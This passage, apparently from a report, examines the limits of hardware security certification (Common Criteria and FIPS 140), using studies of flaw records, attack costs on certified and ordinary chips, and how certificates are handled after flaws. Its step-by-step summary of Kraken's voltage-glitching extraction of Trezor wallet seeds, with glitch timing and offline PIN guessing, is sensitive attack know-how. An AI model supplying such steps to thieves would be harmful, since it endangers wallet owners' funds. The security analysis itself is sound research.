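An evaluation can also leave out an attack by assuming that it won't happen. For example, the evaluation of the certified network camera described earlier treated the network interface as trustworthy. That could be reasonable if the camera had its own cabling in a guarded building. In an ordinary office, though, an intruder who has taken over one laptop is on the same network as the camera. The network is also the easiest way to reach a camera from a distance, so the assumption excluded the attackers that most owners would worry about.

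Protection profiles can also have such gaps. Drimer and colleagues cite a 1999 profile for cash machines in which the manufacturers who wrote it said they had chosen not to include any security policy. The profile also relied on the developer to document vulnerabilities. A cash machine could in principle meet such a profile without having to meet any particular security goal.

The SanDisk report states that the evaluation made no assumptions about where people would use the stick, but it also lists policies for the buyer's organisation that have much the same effect as assumptions. For instance, an administrator must supervise the first set-up of every stick, on an offline computer in secure premises. An organisation that lets employees set up sticks at their desks does not meet this condition, so the certificate gives it little assurance about set-up.

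### Four ways to miss an attack

The table sorts these cases by what the evaluation missed. Some products appear in more than one row.

| What the evaluation missed | Example | Did the gap contradict the certificate or approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong assumption | The network camera, on a network that an intruder can reach | No, because the evaluation had assumed a trustworthy network |
| Excluded or untested interface | The PIN terminals' card line | Yes, since the requirements covered PIN taps |
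| | The SanDisk stick's login commands | Yes, if SySS's finding applies to the certified firmware |
| Excluded life-cycle stage | Setting up the SanDisk stick, and updating its firmware | No, because the report set conditions for the first and excluded the second |
| Vulnerable software on a sound chip | The password check for the USB sticks | Disputed, since NIST blamed software outside the module |

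The evidence is weakest for life-cycle stages, because SySS's attack did not depend on how or where the owner set up the stick. The fourth type also covers Minerva, the timing attack described earlier, if the card's software called the chip's unprotected functions when protected ones were available.

A buyer can spot some of these gaps in advance. Assumptions are in the public security target, and the conditions for set-up and updates are usually in the certification report or the user guidance. Untested interfaces are harder to find. The sentence about SanDisk's login commands is in a paragraph on the scope of the evaluation, and only a reader who already suspects the login would see why it matters. Vulnerable software is the hardest to spot because the documents can't list flaws that their writers haven't noticed.

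Certifying bodies can also get vendors to widen the boundary before they issue a certificate, though vendors often have commercial reasons to keep it narrow. Patel cites a published security target whose revision history shows that the vendor expanded the boundary in response to the certifier's comments. In another security target, the vendor removed some requirements in one revision and added components in a later one. If the vendor publishes the revision history, a buyer can compare versions to see what the vendor first wanted to leave out.

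## Do certified and higher-graded products hold up better than others?

The attacks described so far show that certified products can fail, but not whether they fail less often than other products. One way to find out is to match certificates to public records of security flaws and check whether products with higher grades have fewer or milder flaws, but those records are a poor guide to tamper resistance. Another is to compare what researchers needed to extract keys from certified secure elements and from ordinary chips. The certified chips were harder to attack, but this evidence comes from a handful of cases that researchers picked for their own reasons.

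### Matching certificates to known flaws

The largest study of flaw records, which Janovsky and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in 2024, covers 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. They took the flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products and versions that each publicly known flaw affects.

Certificates and flaw entries often name the same product differently, so the team wrote software to pair them. The software paired two records only if the vendor names were identical, the main version numbers matched and the product names were very similar. Two of the researchers checked the pairings for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89 percent of the pairings correct.

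That check didn't cover pairings the software missed, and the team describes its counts as a lower bound. The true counts may be much higher, because the software found a matching product entry for only 684 certificates, about 13 percent of the total. A product without an entry counts as having no flaws, even if people have found some. Of the 684, more than half (362) had at least one flaw on record, for a total of 3,114 flaws.

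About 41 percent of the flaws became public before the product's certification date and 59 percent after it. Evaluators could not have found the later flaws by searching public sources, although at higher grades they should also look for unknown flaws. The earlier flaws reflect worse on the evaluators, but some are probably false alarms. The software assumes that a flaw in version 5.1 also affects version 5.1.2, so it would count the flaw even if the vendor had fixed it in 5.1.2.

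To compare grades, the team counted only flaws that became public while the product's certificate was valid.

### Do higher grades go with fewer flaws?

The team used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same products. The result is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. When no two products tie, the formula is

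ρ = 1 − 6·Σ*d*² / (*n*·(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of products and *d* is the difference between a product's two ranks. Suppose five invented products have grades 1 to 5 and flaws with average severities of 9, 7, 8, 4 and 5, in that order. Ranked from mildest to most severe, the products come 5th, 3rd, 4th, 1st and 2nd. The differences from their grade ranks are −4, −1, −1, 3 and 3, and their squares add up to 36. The correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, so in this example higher grades mostly go with milder flaws. In the real data many products share a grade, and the usual method gives tied products the average of their ranks.

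The severity figures come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The table shows correlations for the EAL and seven of the components that make it up or that vendors can add to it. If higher grades predict better security, the correlations should be negative.

| Grade | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
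| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Laboratory's own testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Description of the product's interfaces (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Vendor's version control (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Range of items under version control (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Procedure for handling reported flaws (ALC_FLR) | +0.06 | +0.14 |

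EAL has almost no correlation with the number of flaws. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this negative about 16 percent of the time, so the team did not count it as significant. The correlation for AVA_VAN is significant, since chance would produce one that strong only about once in 78,000 samples. But it is very weak, and is significant only because the sample of 2,606 certificates is so large. Squaring the correlation shows that a certificate's AVA_VAN ranking accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in its ranking by number of flaws.

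The links with severity are stronger. EAL accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the severity ranking, and AVA_VAN for about 12 percent. Janovsky and colleagues call these relationships strong, though statisticians would more often call them weak or moderate. The severity results also come from far fewer products, about 190 judging by the published significance figures, because a product without recorded flaws has no average severity.

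Severity is slightly more strongly linked to the grade for the vendor's version control, which involves no attacks, than to the grade for AVA_VAN, the component that covers penetration testing. If penetration testing made products safer, AVA_VAN should have a stronger link than the other components. One explanation is that careful vendors tend to seek higher grades in every component and also make fewer serious mistakes. The evaluation might then identify good vendors without improving their products. A high grade would still help a buyer, but as a reason to trust the vendor rather than the test.

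In the last row of the table, by contrast, products whose vendors committed to a procedure for handling reported flaws had slightly more flaws on record. The team reports no positive associations, but it tested only for negative ones. This one (+0.06) would have been significant at the team's own threshold in a test for positive associations. These vendors probably have more flaws on record because they are more likely to publish the ones they learn about, not because they write worse software. If so, the database partly measures how open vendors are.

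Openness about flaws can also distort their average severity. Suppose one product has a single flaw rated 8, and another has one rated 8 and three rated 4. The second looks safer because its average is 5, although its worst flaw is just as bad. The severity of the worst flaw would better reflect what matters to an attacker. The code in sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis* calculates a correlation with that severity but leaves the result out of the final table.

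### Why flaw records can't settle tamper resistance

The flaws in the study are mostly ordinary software bugs. The most common type, with 892 cases, is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Failures to check input and leaks of sensitive information are the next most common. The list resembles one that other researchers compiled for open-source projects, and none of the ten most common types is specific to physical attack. Severity scores are also lower for flaws that require physical access to the device, so a method of extracting a key on a workbench could be rated fairly mild.

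Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards and similar chips out of the correlations. The only two distinct flaws they found on record for these products were ROCA, which affected 16 certificates, and the flaw behind the attack on Google's Titan key, which affected seven. They say the smart-card industry doesn't report flaws mainly through the public database.

The omission excludes the products for which tamper resistance matters most. Chips and smart cards account for 32.8 percent of all Common Criteria certificates, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*. If the share was similar in the study, only 23 of roughly 1,750 certificates for chips and smart cards, about 1 percent, had a flaw on record, compared with about 10 percent of the other certificates. That low rate is weak evidence for certified chips, because Roche later counted 77 certificates for chips with the EUCLEAK flaw alone,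 more than three times the study's total. The study's total also leaves out the smart card that was broken by the Minerva timing attack, although the database had an entry for that flaw.

Even for other kinds of product, several things could distort the correlations:

- The software counts a flaw in any part of a product, even one outside the evaluated boundary. The team defends this on the grounds that buyers expect the whole product to be secure, but it means that some of the flaws were never the evaluators' responsibility.
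- Product types differ. An operating system contains far more code than an office printer and gives attackers more to look at. If one type usually has higher grades, a correlation across all types partly compares operating systems with printers.
- Researchers look hardest at widely used products, and a product that nobody examines has a clean record.
- Many certificates cover successive versions of one product. Ukrop and Peňáz (2025), in *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications*, list this among the biases of the sec-certs data. Versions of one product tend to share a vendor, a grade and many of the same flaws, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

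The grades are also imprecise. Patel writes that the depth of a vulnerability analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, so two products with the same AVA_VAN grade may have been examined to quite different depths.

Random errors, such as missed flaws and uneven testing, would tend to hide a real link, so the true correlation between grade and number of flaws could be stronger than −0.08. Differences between vendors and product types could create a correlation between grade and severity even if evaluation had no effect. The study can't separate these effects. It also contains no uncertified products, so it can't show whether certified products hold up better than uncertified ones. It offers weak evidence that higher-graded software and network products hold up better, and no evidence either way for chips.

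### Earlier and later studies

In a narrower study, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (2014), Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier looked at databases and operating systems certified at EAL4+ and searched for each product by hand in the National Vulnerability Database. They also separated products under a maintenance agreement from the rest. Such an agreement lets a vendor update a certified product without a full new evaluation.

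Among databases, 25 percent of the maintained products had known flaws, compared with 85 percent of the others. For maintained operating systems the figure was 22 percent. A chart in the same paper lists only 13 databases at around this level, so each database percentage probably covers just a few products. Maintenance might matter more than the original grade, but the difference could also be due to age, if vendors mostly maintain their newest versions. Kaluvuri and colleagues don't claim that the flaws affected the certified configurations, and because every product had the same grade, their figures can't show whether a higher grade would have helped.

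Their other findings suggest why grades are hard to compare. On average, only about 14 percent of certified products conformed to a protection profile. The databases and operating systems they examined also varied widely in how many security requirements they claimed to meet, even at the same assurance level, so ranking them by EAL compares products with different security claims.

No one appears to have published new correlations between requirements and flaws since 2024, although the data have grown. Ukrop and Peňáz counted 6,446 Common Criteria certificates in October 2025, about 1,100 more than in the original study. A March 2026 presentation by Matyas and Svenda, two members of the sec-certs team, lists this analysis as one of the tool's functions but gives no new results. The team's other recent work examines how certified products depend on one another. The sec-certs project updates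 its data weekly and publishes its code, so anyone could repeat the analysis.

No comparable figures exist for FIPS 140. Janovsky (2024), in *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates*, lists matching modules to known flaws among the things his team was "failing at". His example is TPM-Fail, the 2019 timing attack. The flaw's database entry names the STMicroelectronics chip without a firmware version, and a validated module has the same chip but different firmware. Software that matched them by name would flag the module for a flaw it might not have.

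### How to read the memory of an ordinary chip

Attack costs reflect tamper resistance more directly, since they measure what an attacker holding the device needs. Hardware wallets are a useful comparison because they store secrets worth stealing, and some keep them in ordinary chips.

A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. The keys all derive from a single secret, called the seed. Two early Trezor wallets, the One and the Model T, stored an encrypted copy of the seed in a microcontroller, a cheap general-purpose chip. On 31 January 2020, the security team of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken announced that it had found a way to extract the seed with 15 minutes of physical access (Abdel-Qader, 2020, *Kraken Says Trezor Wallets Can be Hacked in 15 Minutes*).

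The attack uses voltage glitching, which means cutting the chip's power supply for an instant so that it makes a mistake. It has three steps:

1. When the chip starts up, it checks a setting that disables its built-in loader, a program that can read and write the chip's memory. A glitch about 180 millionths of a second into the start-up makes the chip misread the setting and switch the loader on.
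2. The loader still checks the protection setting each time it receives a command to read memory. A second glitch, timed to coincide with that check, makes it carry out the command anyway and return up to 256 bytes. The attacker repeats this until all the memory has been copied.
3. The copied seed is still encrypted with a key derived from the owner's PIN. The attacker tries PINs on an ordinary computer, where the wallet can't limit the number of guesses. At Kraken's rate of 85 guesses a second, every four-digit PIN takes less than two minutes.

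Kraken spent several hundred dollars on equipment and estimated that criminals could mass-produce an attack device for about $75. The weakness is in the microcontroller's permanent start-up code, so Trezor could not fix it with new firmware. Owners could protect themselves by adding a passphrase, which the wallet doesn't store.

### Certified and uncertified chips side by side

The table sets the Trezor attack beside three attacks on certified chips and cards described earlier.

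| Target | Type of chip | Equipment | Time with the device | Research effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trezor One and Model T (Kraken, 2020) | Ordinary microcontroller | Several hundred dollars, or perhaps $75 if mass-produced | 15 minutes | Unpublished, but built on earlier public attacks |
| Athena smart card (Minerva, 2019) | Certified | Timing measurements only | Long enough for about 2,100 signatures | Unpublished |
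| Google Titan key (NinjaLab, 2021) | Certified | Equipment to record the chip's emissions | About 10 hours | Needed a programmable practice card |
| YubiKey 5 (EUCLEAK, 2024) | Certified | About €10,000, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope that may not be necessary | Less than an hour | Two years with long breaks, and a practice card |

The YubiKey attack needed equipment costing at least ten times as much as Kraken's and a specialist's work over two years. Roche also obtained much less, because each recording yields the key for only one website, while Kraken's attack yields the seed, which controls everything in the wallet.

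ENISA's points table gives a more even comparison. EUCLEAK scored about 22 points. If we generously assume that an expert needed more than a month to find the Trezor attack with standard equipment, finding it is worth 11 points. Repeating it adds 2 points for a proficient attacker, 2 for the equipment and none for time, because it takes less than an hour. The total of 15 is one point below the minimum for even AVA_VAN.1. An attack by a criminal with a ready-made $75 device would score lower still.

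By this unofficial scoring, the certified chip was two bands better than the ordinary one. That advantage is smaller than the certificates implied, since the YubiKey's chip was supposed to resist attacks scoring up to 30.

The costs of attacking certified and ordinary chips also overlap. The attack on the Athena card needed no glitching or equipment for recording emissions, so it was probably as cheap as Kraken's. A thief can break a key generated by a chip with the ROCA flaw without having the chip. A certified chip is likely to be harder to attack than an ordinary one, but a buyer can't assume this is true of every certified chip.

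### How much of the advantage comes from certification?

Secure elements and ordinary microcontrollers differ in more than their certificates. Kraken says that the chips in the Trezor wallets "are not designed to store secrets". A chip maker that wants to sell to banks would add shields and sensors even without certification, so the certificate might only confirm protection the design already provided. Researchers would need to compare certified chips with uncertified ones designed for the same purpose to separate the effect of certification from that of design.

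Hériveaux's *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* describes the ATECC508A as a secure memory chip that anyone can buy without signing a non-disclosure agreement. The paper contrasts it with secure elements, which accredited laboratories evaluate. The chip had a metal shield, its own clock and sensors to detect voltage glitches, so Kraken's method would have been much harder to use on it. But it had no protection against lasers, and Hériveaux attacked it with one. A laboratory testing a smart-card chip at AVA_VAN.5 has to consider laser attacks, so a vendor seeking that grade has a strong reason to defend against them. Certification could therefore improve a chip rather than just label it, though one example can't show how often that happens.

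Trezor's wallets offer a rough before-and-after comparison. Its Safe line added a certified secure element, the Optiga Trust M. Ledger's *Why Secure Elements make a crucial difference to Hardware Wallet Security* (2025) credits the new chip with "huge security improvements" over the older models, which had allowed physical seed recovery. Although Ledger competes with Trezor, the finding supports its sales pitch because it also builds its own wallets around secure elements.

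Ledger also found that the Safe wallets still performed critical cryptographic operations on a microcontroller. According to crypto.news' *Trezor Safe devices still vulnerable to physical supply chain attacks, Ledger says*, this was a relabelled standard chip from a family known to be vulnerable to voltage glitching. As with the PIN terminals and USB sticks, the attackers bypassed the certified part. Trezor said that its Safe 5 was not vulnerable to the same attack because its microcontroller resists glitching better, according to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias. Two wallets with the same certified chip can therefore differ in how well they resist an attack because their ordinary chips differ.

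### Which attacks get published?

Researchers mostly publish attacks that work, so even long, unsuccessful efforts to break a certified chip would probably go unreported. This would make certified chips look weaker than they are. Attacks on ordinary chips are quicker to try, so the published record may include more of them, and later teams can build on their methods, as Kraken did.

Secrecy also increases the effort an attack requires. The makers of secure elements often restrict who can program their chips or read the documentation. Janovsky and colleagues note that the researchers who broke the Titan key considered it very hard to attack a commercial secure element without inside knowledge, so they found a similar card that they could control. Roche did the same for the YubiKey. Some of the two years he spent on EUCLEAK therefore reflects how hard it was to learn about the chip, not how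 well it protected its keys. ENISA's table awards points for secrecy, but the benefit can disappear once attackers can buy a similar card to practice on.

A chip with an open design is easier to study, so finding a flaw in it is weak evidence that it is worse than a closed chip that fewer people have examined. Trezor's Safe 7 wallet contains TROPIC01, which the company calls "an open and auditable secure element". *Ledger Donjon Discloses Vulnerability in Trezor TROPIC 01 Chip* (Castro, 2026) reports that Ledger's researchers and the chip's maker disclosed a flaw in it in June 2026. Particle News' *Ledger Donjon finds hardware flaw in TROPIC01 chip* adds that an attacker needs physical access and laser equipment, and that a normal remote update can't fix the flaw. Trezor says that customers' funds are safe because two other chips also protect them.

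A few laboratories also produce much of this record. Ledger's team did the work on the ATECC508A, the Trezor Safe wallets and TROPIC01, and its *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports gaining low-level access to a MediaTek smartphone chip. The technical findings can be sound even though Ledger benefits from them, but because it sells wallets with secure elements, it has more reason to investigate its rivals' microcontrollers than its own suppliers' chips.

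These effects don't all bias the comparison in the same direction, so it is hard to say how far the true advantage of certified chips differs from the one in the table. The gap in equipment costs is probably too wide for selection alone to explain, but it is much less certain that evaluation caused it.

### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would start with products rather than attacks, comparing pairs of chips that do the same job, date from the same period and differ mainly in whether they are certified. Testing whether higher-graded chips hold up better would also require chips with different AVA_VAN grades, which may be hard to find because vendors of smart-card chips so often choose AVA_VAN.5.

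The same teams would then attack every chip, with the same equipment and time limit. Ideally, they wouldn't know which chips were certified. The organisers could have the chips repackaged with new markings, much as Trezor's microcontroller was relabelled, although an experienced attacker might still recognise a chip after opening it. The teams would also need equal access to documentation and programmable samples for every chip, so that the results measured the chip's resistance rather than its maker's secrecy.

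The teams would have to report every attempt, including failures. A chip that survived three months of attacks would count as having resisted for at least three months. Leaving out unbroken chips would bias the results against the strongest ones.

Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose the teams could break 60 percent of uncertified chips and 30 percent of certified ones within the time limit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the organisers would need about 42 chips of each kind. ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take three person-months, so testing all 84 would take 21 person-years of specialist work. There may not be 42 suitable uncertified chips on the market, and a smaller trial could reliably detect only a larger difference.

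Certifying bodies may be able to learn much of this more easily. Their laboratories already attack each chip for months, and vendors can change a design when an attack succeeds. If the bodies published how many chips failed at first, how the successful attacks scored and what the vendors changed, outsiders could compare the same chips before and after evaluation, without having to find a similar uncertified chip for each one.

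## Why do evaluations miss flaws, and what happens to the certificate afterwards?

The laboratory that evaluated Infineon's chips had access to the source code, yet it missed a leak that Roche found with a practice card and a probe. Critics and researchers mostly blame missed flaws on four things: the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, the laboratory has limited time, outsiders can't check its work, and many products rely on the same few certified components. When someone finds a flaw, the certificate often stays valid, and owners may have to choose between the certified version of a product and the patched one.

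### Who chooses the laboratory?

In both schemes, the vendor picks an accredited laboratory and normally pays it. Anderson and Fuloria argued in 2009, and Murdoch, Bond and Anderson in 2012, that this gives laboratories a reason to be lenient with their customers. Patel summarises their argument as a "market for lemons", an economist's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so won't pay more for the good ones.

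Suppose two laboratories charge the same fee. One usually finishes in nine months. The other searches harder, finds a serious flaw in a third of products and takes fifteen months. Products that pass at either laboratory get the same certificate, so buyers see no difference. A vendor that can't sell to governments until it has a certificate will probably choose the faster laboratory, and the careful one will lose customers unless it searches less.

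The vendor's influence begins before the laboratory starts work. Patel cites conference reports in which laboratory staff say that outside consultants often write the security target and the user guidance. He says a consultant may aim for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate.

The bodies that run the schemes reply that a government office checks the laboratories. NIST points out that each FIPS 140 laboratory is independent and accredited, and that the validation programme reviews every submission. Common Criteria certifying bodies also review the laboratory's work. In the US evaluations Patel describes, the evaluator has to record each test in enough detail for a sceptical reviewer to reconstruct it, usually with screenshots and network traffic captures. This makes it difficult to pass a product without testing it.

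A reviewer can more easily check the tests a laboratory ran than notice the ones it should have run. Even the records of the tests it did run have gaps. If an evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the network capture shows encrypted traffic and then a closed connection. The reviewer can see that the device refused the login, but must rely on the evaluator's notes to know that the wrong password was the reason.

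The conflict of interest is real, but the evidence that it causes missed flaws is mostly circumstantial. The best-known case is the British PIN terminals, whose approving body refused to name the laboratory. EUCLEAK also fits the theory, because one laboratory did all the evaluations of the affected chips, but the same people using the same methods could have overlooked the leak without any commercial pressure. Patel traces seven of his nine kinds of evaluation failure to decisions within the product team's control, most of them made before the evaluation began, and blames little on lazy evaluators or dishonest vendors. He used to work for a laboratory, which may incline him to that view. A better test would be to send the same product to two laboratories, one chosen by the vendor and one by the certifying body.

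### What does vulnerability analysis involve?

In US evaluations of network products, "vulnerability analysis" usually means the search described earlier for publicly known flaws. Patel writes that buyers who hear the term imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on a product.

Evaluators search for published flaws by component name, so if a router contains an outdated encryption library and the vendor doesn't mention it, the evaluator has no reason to look up that library's flaws. The search also can't find flaws published after it ends. The methodology tells evaluators to search, form hypotheses and test them, but no step can guarantee that they find an unknown flaw.

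Evaluators spend much of their time producing evidence. A US evaluation includes hundreds of prescribed tests, each with its own records, and a laboratory may be evaluating several devices at once. If the vendor changes the software halfway through, weeks of records may become useless.

Checking a device's random numbers, for example, can take a lot of effort. The evaluator needs raw output from the physical source of randomness, often more than the device can store. Patel describes scripts that compress the data and move it off the device in pieces. The source may also be inside another company's chip, in which case the product's vendor can't document it and the chip's maker may be unwilling to.

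Some tests use a modified version of the product, not the one customers buy. For example, a device may have to shut down if its self-test fails, but an evaluator often can't make the self-test fail from outside. The vendor then supplies a version in which the evaluator can trigger the failure.

Patel's account is one evaluator's view, and he says vulnerability analysis was the part of evaluation furthest from his hands-on work. He doesn't describe a smart-card laboratory, where evaluators working at AVA_VAN.5 must attack the chip themselves.

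Those evaluators also run out of time. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip, while Roche spent two years on EUCLEAK, with long breaks. A simple model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose a searcher has the same chance of finding a flaw in any month, and needs 24 months on average. The chance of finding it within three months is

1 − e^(−3/24) ≈ 12%

Ten independent searches of that length would together have a 71 percent chance of finding it, and 80 would almost certainly succeed. Evaluators should do better, since they have the source code and samples with some protections switched off. Yet about 80 evaluations missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK, probably because so many of them were renewals rather than independent searches. The evaluators may also have all believed that this form of the calculation was safe.

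For smart cards, the schemes guard against missed attacks mainly with a shared catalogue of attacks. A laboratory that works through it should catch a known attack even if none of its staff would have thought of it, but the catalogue can't do the same for a new attack. Finding ROCA, for instance, required an insight into the structure of Infineon's primes that the evaluators apparently didn't have.

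Patel suggests that vendors give the laboratory a full list of a product's components, and pay separately for deeper attacks if the product will face capable adversaries. Both would help, though the second relies on the vendor being willing to pay to find flaws in its own product. He also notes that histories of the US criteria that preceded the Common Criteria record similar complaints, including that evaluations were too slow for the product cycle and that certified configurations differed from the ones people used. That suggests the problems come from certification in general rather than from the current standard.

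### Can anyone repeat the tests?

Outsiders can repeat part of a US evaluation because the protection profile and its test procedures are public. But they won't know how thoroughly the laboratory searched for vulnerabilities, because its full report is secret.

Attack details and scores for smart-card chips are also restricted. Tamper resistance matters most for these chips, but outsiders can check less about them than about other certified products.

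Patel's duty of confidentiality prevents him from naming clients or giving their test results, so he takes his specific examples from published documents and makes no claim about how often each kind of failure occurs.

Certifying bodies have reasons to keep the reports secret, since publishing them could help attackers and expose the vendor's designs. But they could reveal more without giving attackers instructions. Patel suggests that certificates could show which requirements had thorough testing and which had little, how far the vulnerability search went, and the exact certified configuration in a form that software can check, though he isn't sure that buyers would read the added information.

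### How many products rely on the same chips?

Most smart cards go through a composite evaluation. A laboratory first evaluates the chip, often with its cryptographic library. When another company puts its software on the chip, the laboratory evaluates the software and checks that it uses the chip as the chip's guidance requires, but doesn't retest the chip from scratch. This saves money, but a flaw in the chip can pass into every product built on it.

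Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, searched the public documents of all 5,394 products with Common Criteria certificates up to November 2023 for mentions of other certificates, and found 2,712 references. A reference could mean that one product reused part of another, or that it replaced an earlier version. To tell these apart, two of the researchers read 400 of the references, and the team used half of those to train a program to sort the rest. The team expects the sorting to be right more than 90 percent of the time.

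About 62 percent of smart cards and similar chips reused something from another certified product, compared with 12 percent of related products, such as those for trusted computing and digital signatures, and 3 percent of everything else. The most widely reused component was an Infineon chip, the M7794 A2, with the version of the RSA library that was vulnerable to the ROCA attack. Another 77 certified products relied on it, directly or through another product.

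According to the paper's summary, about a dozen components support at least a tenth of all certified products. The detailed results mostly concern smart cards. In November 2023, the ten most widely reused products supported 23 percent of smart cards with valid certificates, or about 8 or 9 percent of all valid certificates, going by the paper's other figures. A few more components, and products outside the smart-card category, could bring the share to a tenth. *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the same finding with almost 6,000 certificates.

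A reference from one product to another doesn't prove that a flaw would spread, because the first product may not use the faulty part. The 2024 study checked this by hand in 15 groups of connected products. Across these groups, 170 of the 245 references leading to the most widely reused component (69 percent) came from products that used the whole component. The study left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big, so the figure may be different there. More widely reused components also tended to have higher EALs (a correlation of 0.23), so a serious flaw in one would affect products that buyers had particular reason to trust.

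Janovsky and colleagues argue that reuse improves security, because evaluators examine each layer separately and analysts can follow the references to find products that a flaw might affect. But the references can miss an affected product, as Estonia's experience with ROCA showed.

The German and Dutch schemes reduce the risk by requiring a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. The researchers checked how old the component certificates were when composite products were certified. In the Dutch scheme, 1 percent of certificates relied on a component certificate older than 18 months, compared with 23 percent in the German scheme. The same measure gave 19 percent in France, or 4 percent for certificates since 2020, and 57 percent in Spain. Some of the older components may have had unpublished reassessments, so the true figures could be lower.

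Products can also be certified while relying on components whose certificates have already moved to the archive. After removing errors in the data, the researchers found only 14 such products. Eight were versions of one network connector, the KoCoBox MED+. The latest received its certificate in June 2023, almost three years after the smart card inside it lost its active status. After a component's certificate moves to the archive, at least one active product usually relies on the component for more than a year.

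### What happens to a Common Criteria certificate after a flaw?

Common Criteria certificates normally last five years. Publishing a flaw doesn't end one automatically, as the case of the SanDisk stick showed.

If the vendor fixes the flaw with a minor change, the certifying body can extend the certificate to the new version and publish a maintenance report describing the change. A bigger change requires a re-evaluation. Patel says this process moves much more slowly than attackers do, so some customers run a patched product without a valid certificate and others run a certified product with a known flaw.

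Vendors can also leave the flawed part out of the next certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues found some that did this instead of fixing the flaw and recertifying the product. The researchers accept that this can be justified, for instance when nobody can update the component. BSI's 2024 certificate for one of Infineon's oldest chips excluded the cryptographic libraries and may be such a case. The new certificate is accurate, but customers with the old product still have the flawed code, and a buyer who sees only that the chip is certified may not notice the exclusion.

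The public documents don't always explain what happened. In one case, four certificates were archived together after someone discovered a vulnerability. The vendors quickly obtained new certificates that reused the old evaluation results. The certificate for the CombICAO Applet v3, an electronic passport product certified afterwards, still cites the compromised components, but its security target omits them. The researchers could only guess why. It may be a clerical error, or the flaw may have become public after the evaluation ended but before the certificate was issued.

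The EU's certification scheme, set up by a 2024 regulation, has newer ways of handling updates. Patel notes that these still apply to a named version of a product, so they don't remove the delay between a patch and its certificate.

### What happens to a FIPS 140 certificate after a flaw?

According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs*, when a vendor patches a validated cryptographic module, the patched version is not validated, because no laboratory has tested the new code. The original version, with its known flaw, stays validated unless NIST revokes the certificate, as it did with the YubiKey 4.

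A vendor can have the patch validated more quickly than a new module. atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) describes the process under FIPS 140-2. If the flaw was on the public CVE list of vulnerabilities, the laboratory reran the relevant tests and submitted an updated report. NIST waived its fee, processed the report faster and added the new version to the existing certificate without changing the expiry date. If more than 30 percent of the security-relevant parts had changed, the vendor needed the equivalent of a new validation. FIPS 140-3 also has a submission type for CVE fixes, and Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* lists it among those that NIST accepts for interim certificates.

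This makes it easier for a vendor to fix a flaw but doesn't require the vendor to do so. Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) contrasts FIPS 140 with schemes that require a process for managing vulnerabilities, and gives the Common Criteria as an example. However, the Common Criteria's procedure for handling reported flaws is an optional component that many certificates don't include.

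### Patched or certified?

When a patch for a flaw comes out, an organisation that must use certified products can either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version and the flaw. Security teams would normally install the patch, but an auditor may object.

Sometimes the organisation can't make the choice itself. Hurst gives the example of a product with its own copy of the OpenSSL library built in. Updating OpenSSL on the computer doesn't change that copy, and one program may contain several. The customer has to wait for the manufacturer to release a version with the right library.

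The change from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 created a similar problem for organisations whose modules had no known flaw. A cloud provider's old module could move to NIST's historical list before NIST had validated its replacement. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, says the provider can switch to a different module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Otherwise it can keep the old module or move early to the new one, but should record either decision as an open vulnerability. An auditor's list could therefore include a vulnerability when the only known problem is the module's certification status.

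Patel suggests ways to make the conflict less common. Vendors could design their products so that security patches rarely touch the evaluated functions, and state in the guidance which updates preserve the certified configuration. They could also add a command that reports whether a device is still in that configuration, which some vendors already ship tools to check. None of these would help a product that changes every week, such as a cloud service. Schemes might instead certify the process that produces each version, but Patel says nobody has a workable way to do that yet.

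Owners of many secure elements don't have this choice, because they can't install a patch at all.

### The FIPS 140-3 backlog

The wait for a new certificate has been long. In April 2025, OpenSSL released version 3.5, which added algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. It received its FIPS 140-3 certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. Vendors that use the module must still build it into their products and test it there.

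An Intel module spent at least 341 days on NIST's list of modules in process, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, and for 250 of those days it was waiting for review to begin. An Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the list, including 329 before review, according to its sec-certs entry. In both cases the wait was far longer than the review, but two modules are too few to establish a typical wait.

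In June 2024, NIST began processing interim validations, which carry a special caveat, to clear the queue. Lawlor, speaking for a testing company in October 2025, said this hadn't shortened the wait much. He reported a plan for "focused reviews" of some modules, such as Level 1 software, aimed at clearing the queue by mid-2026.

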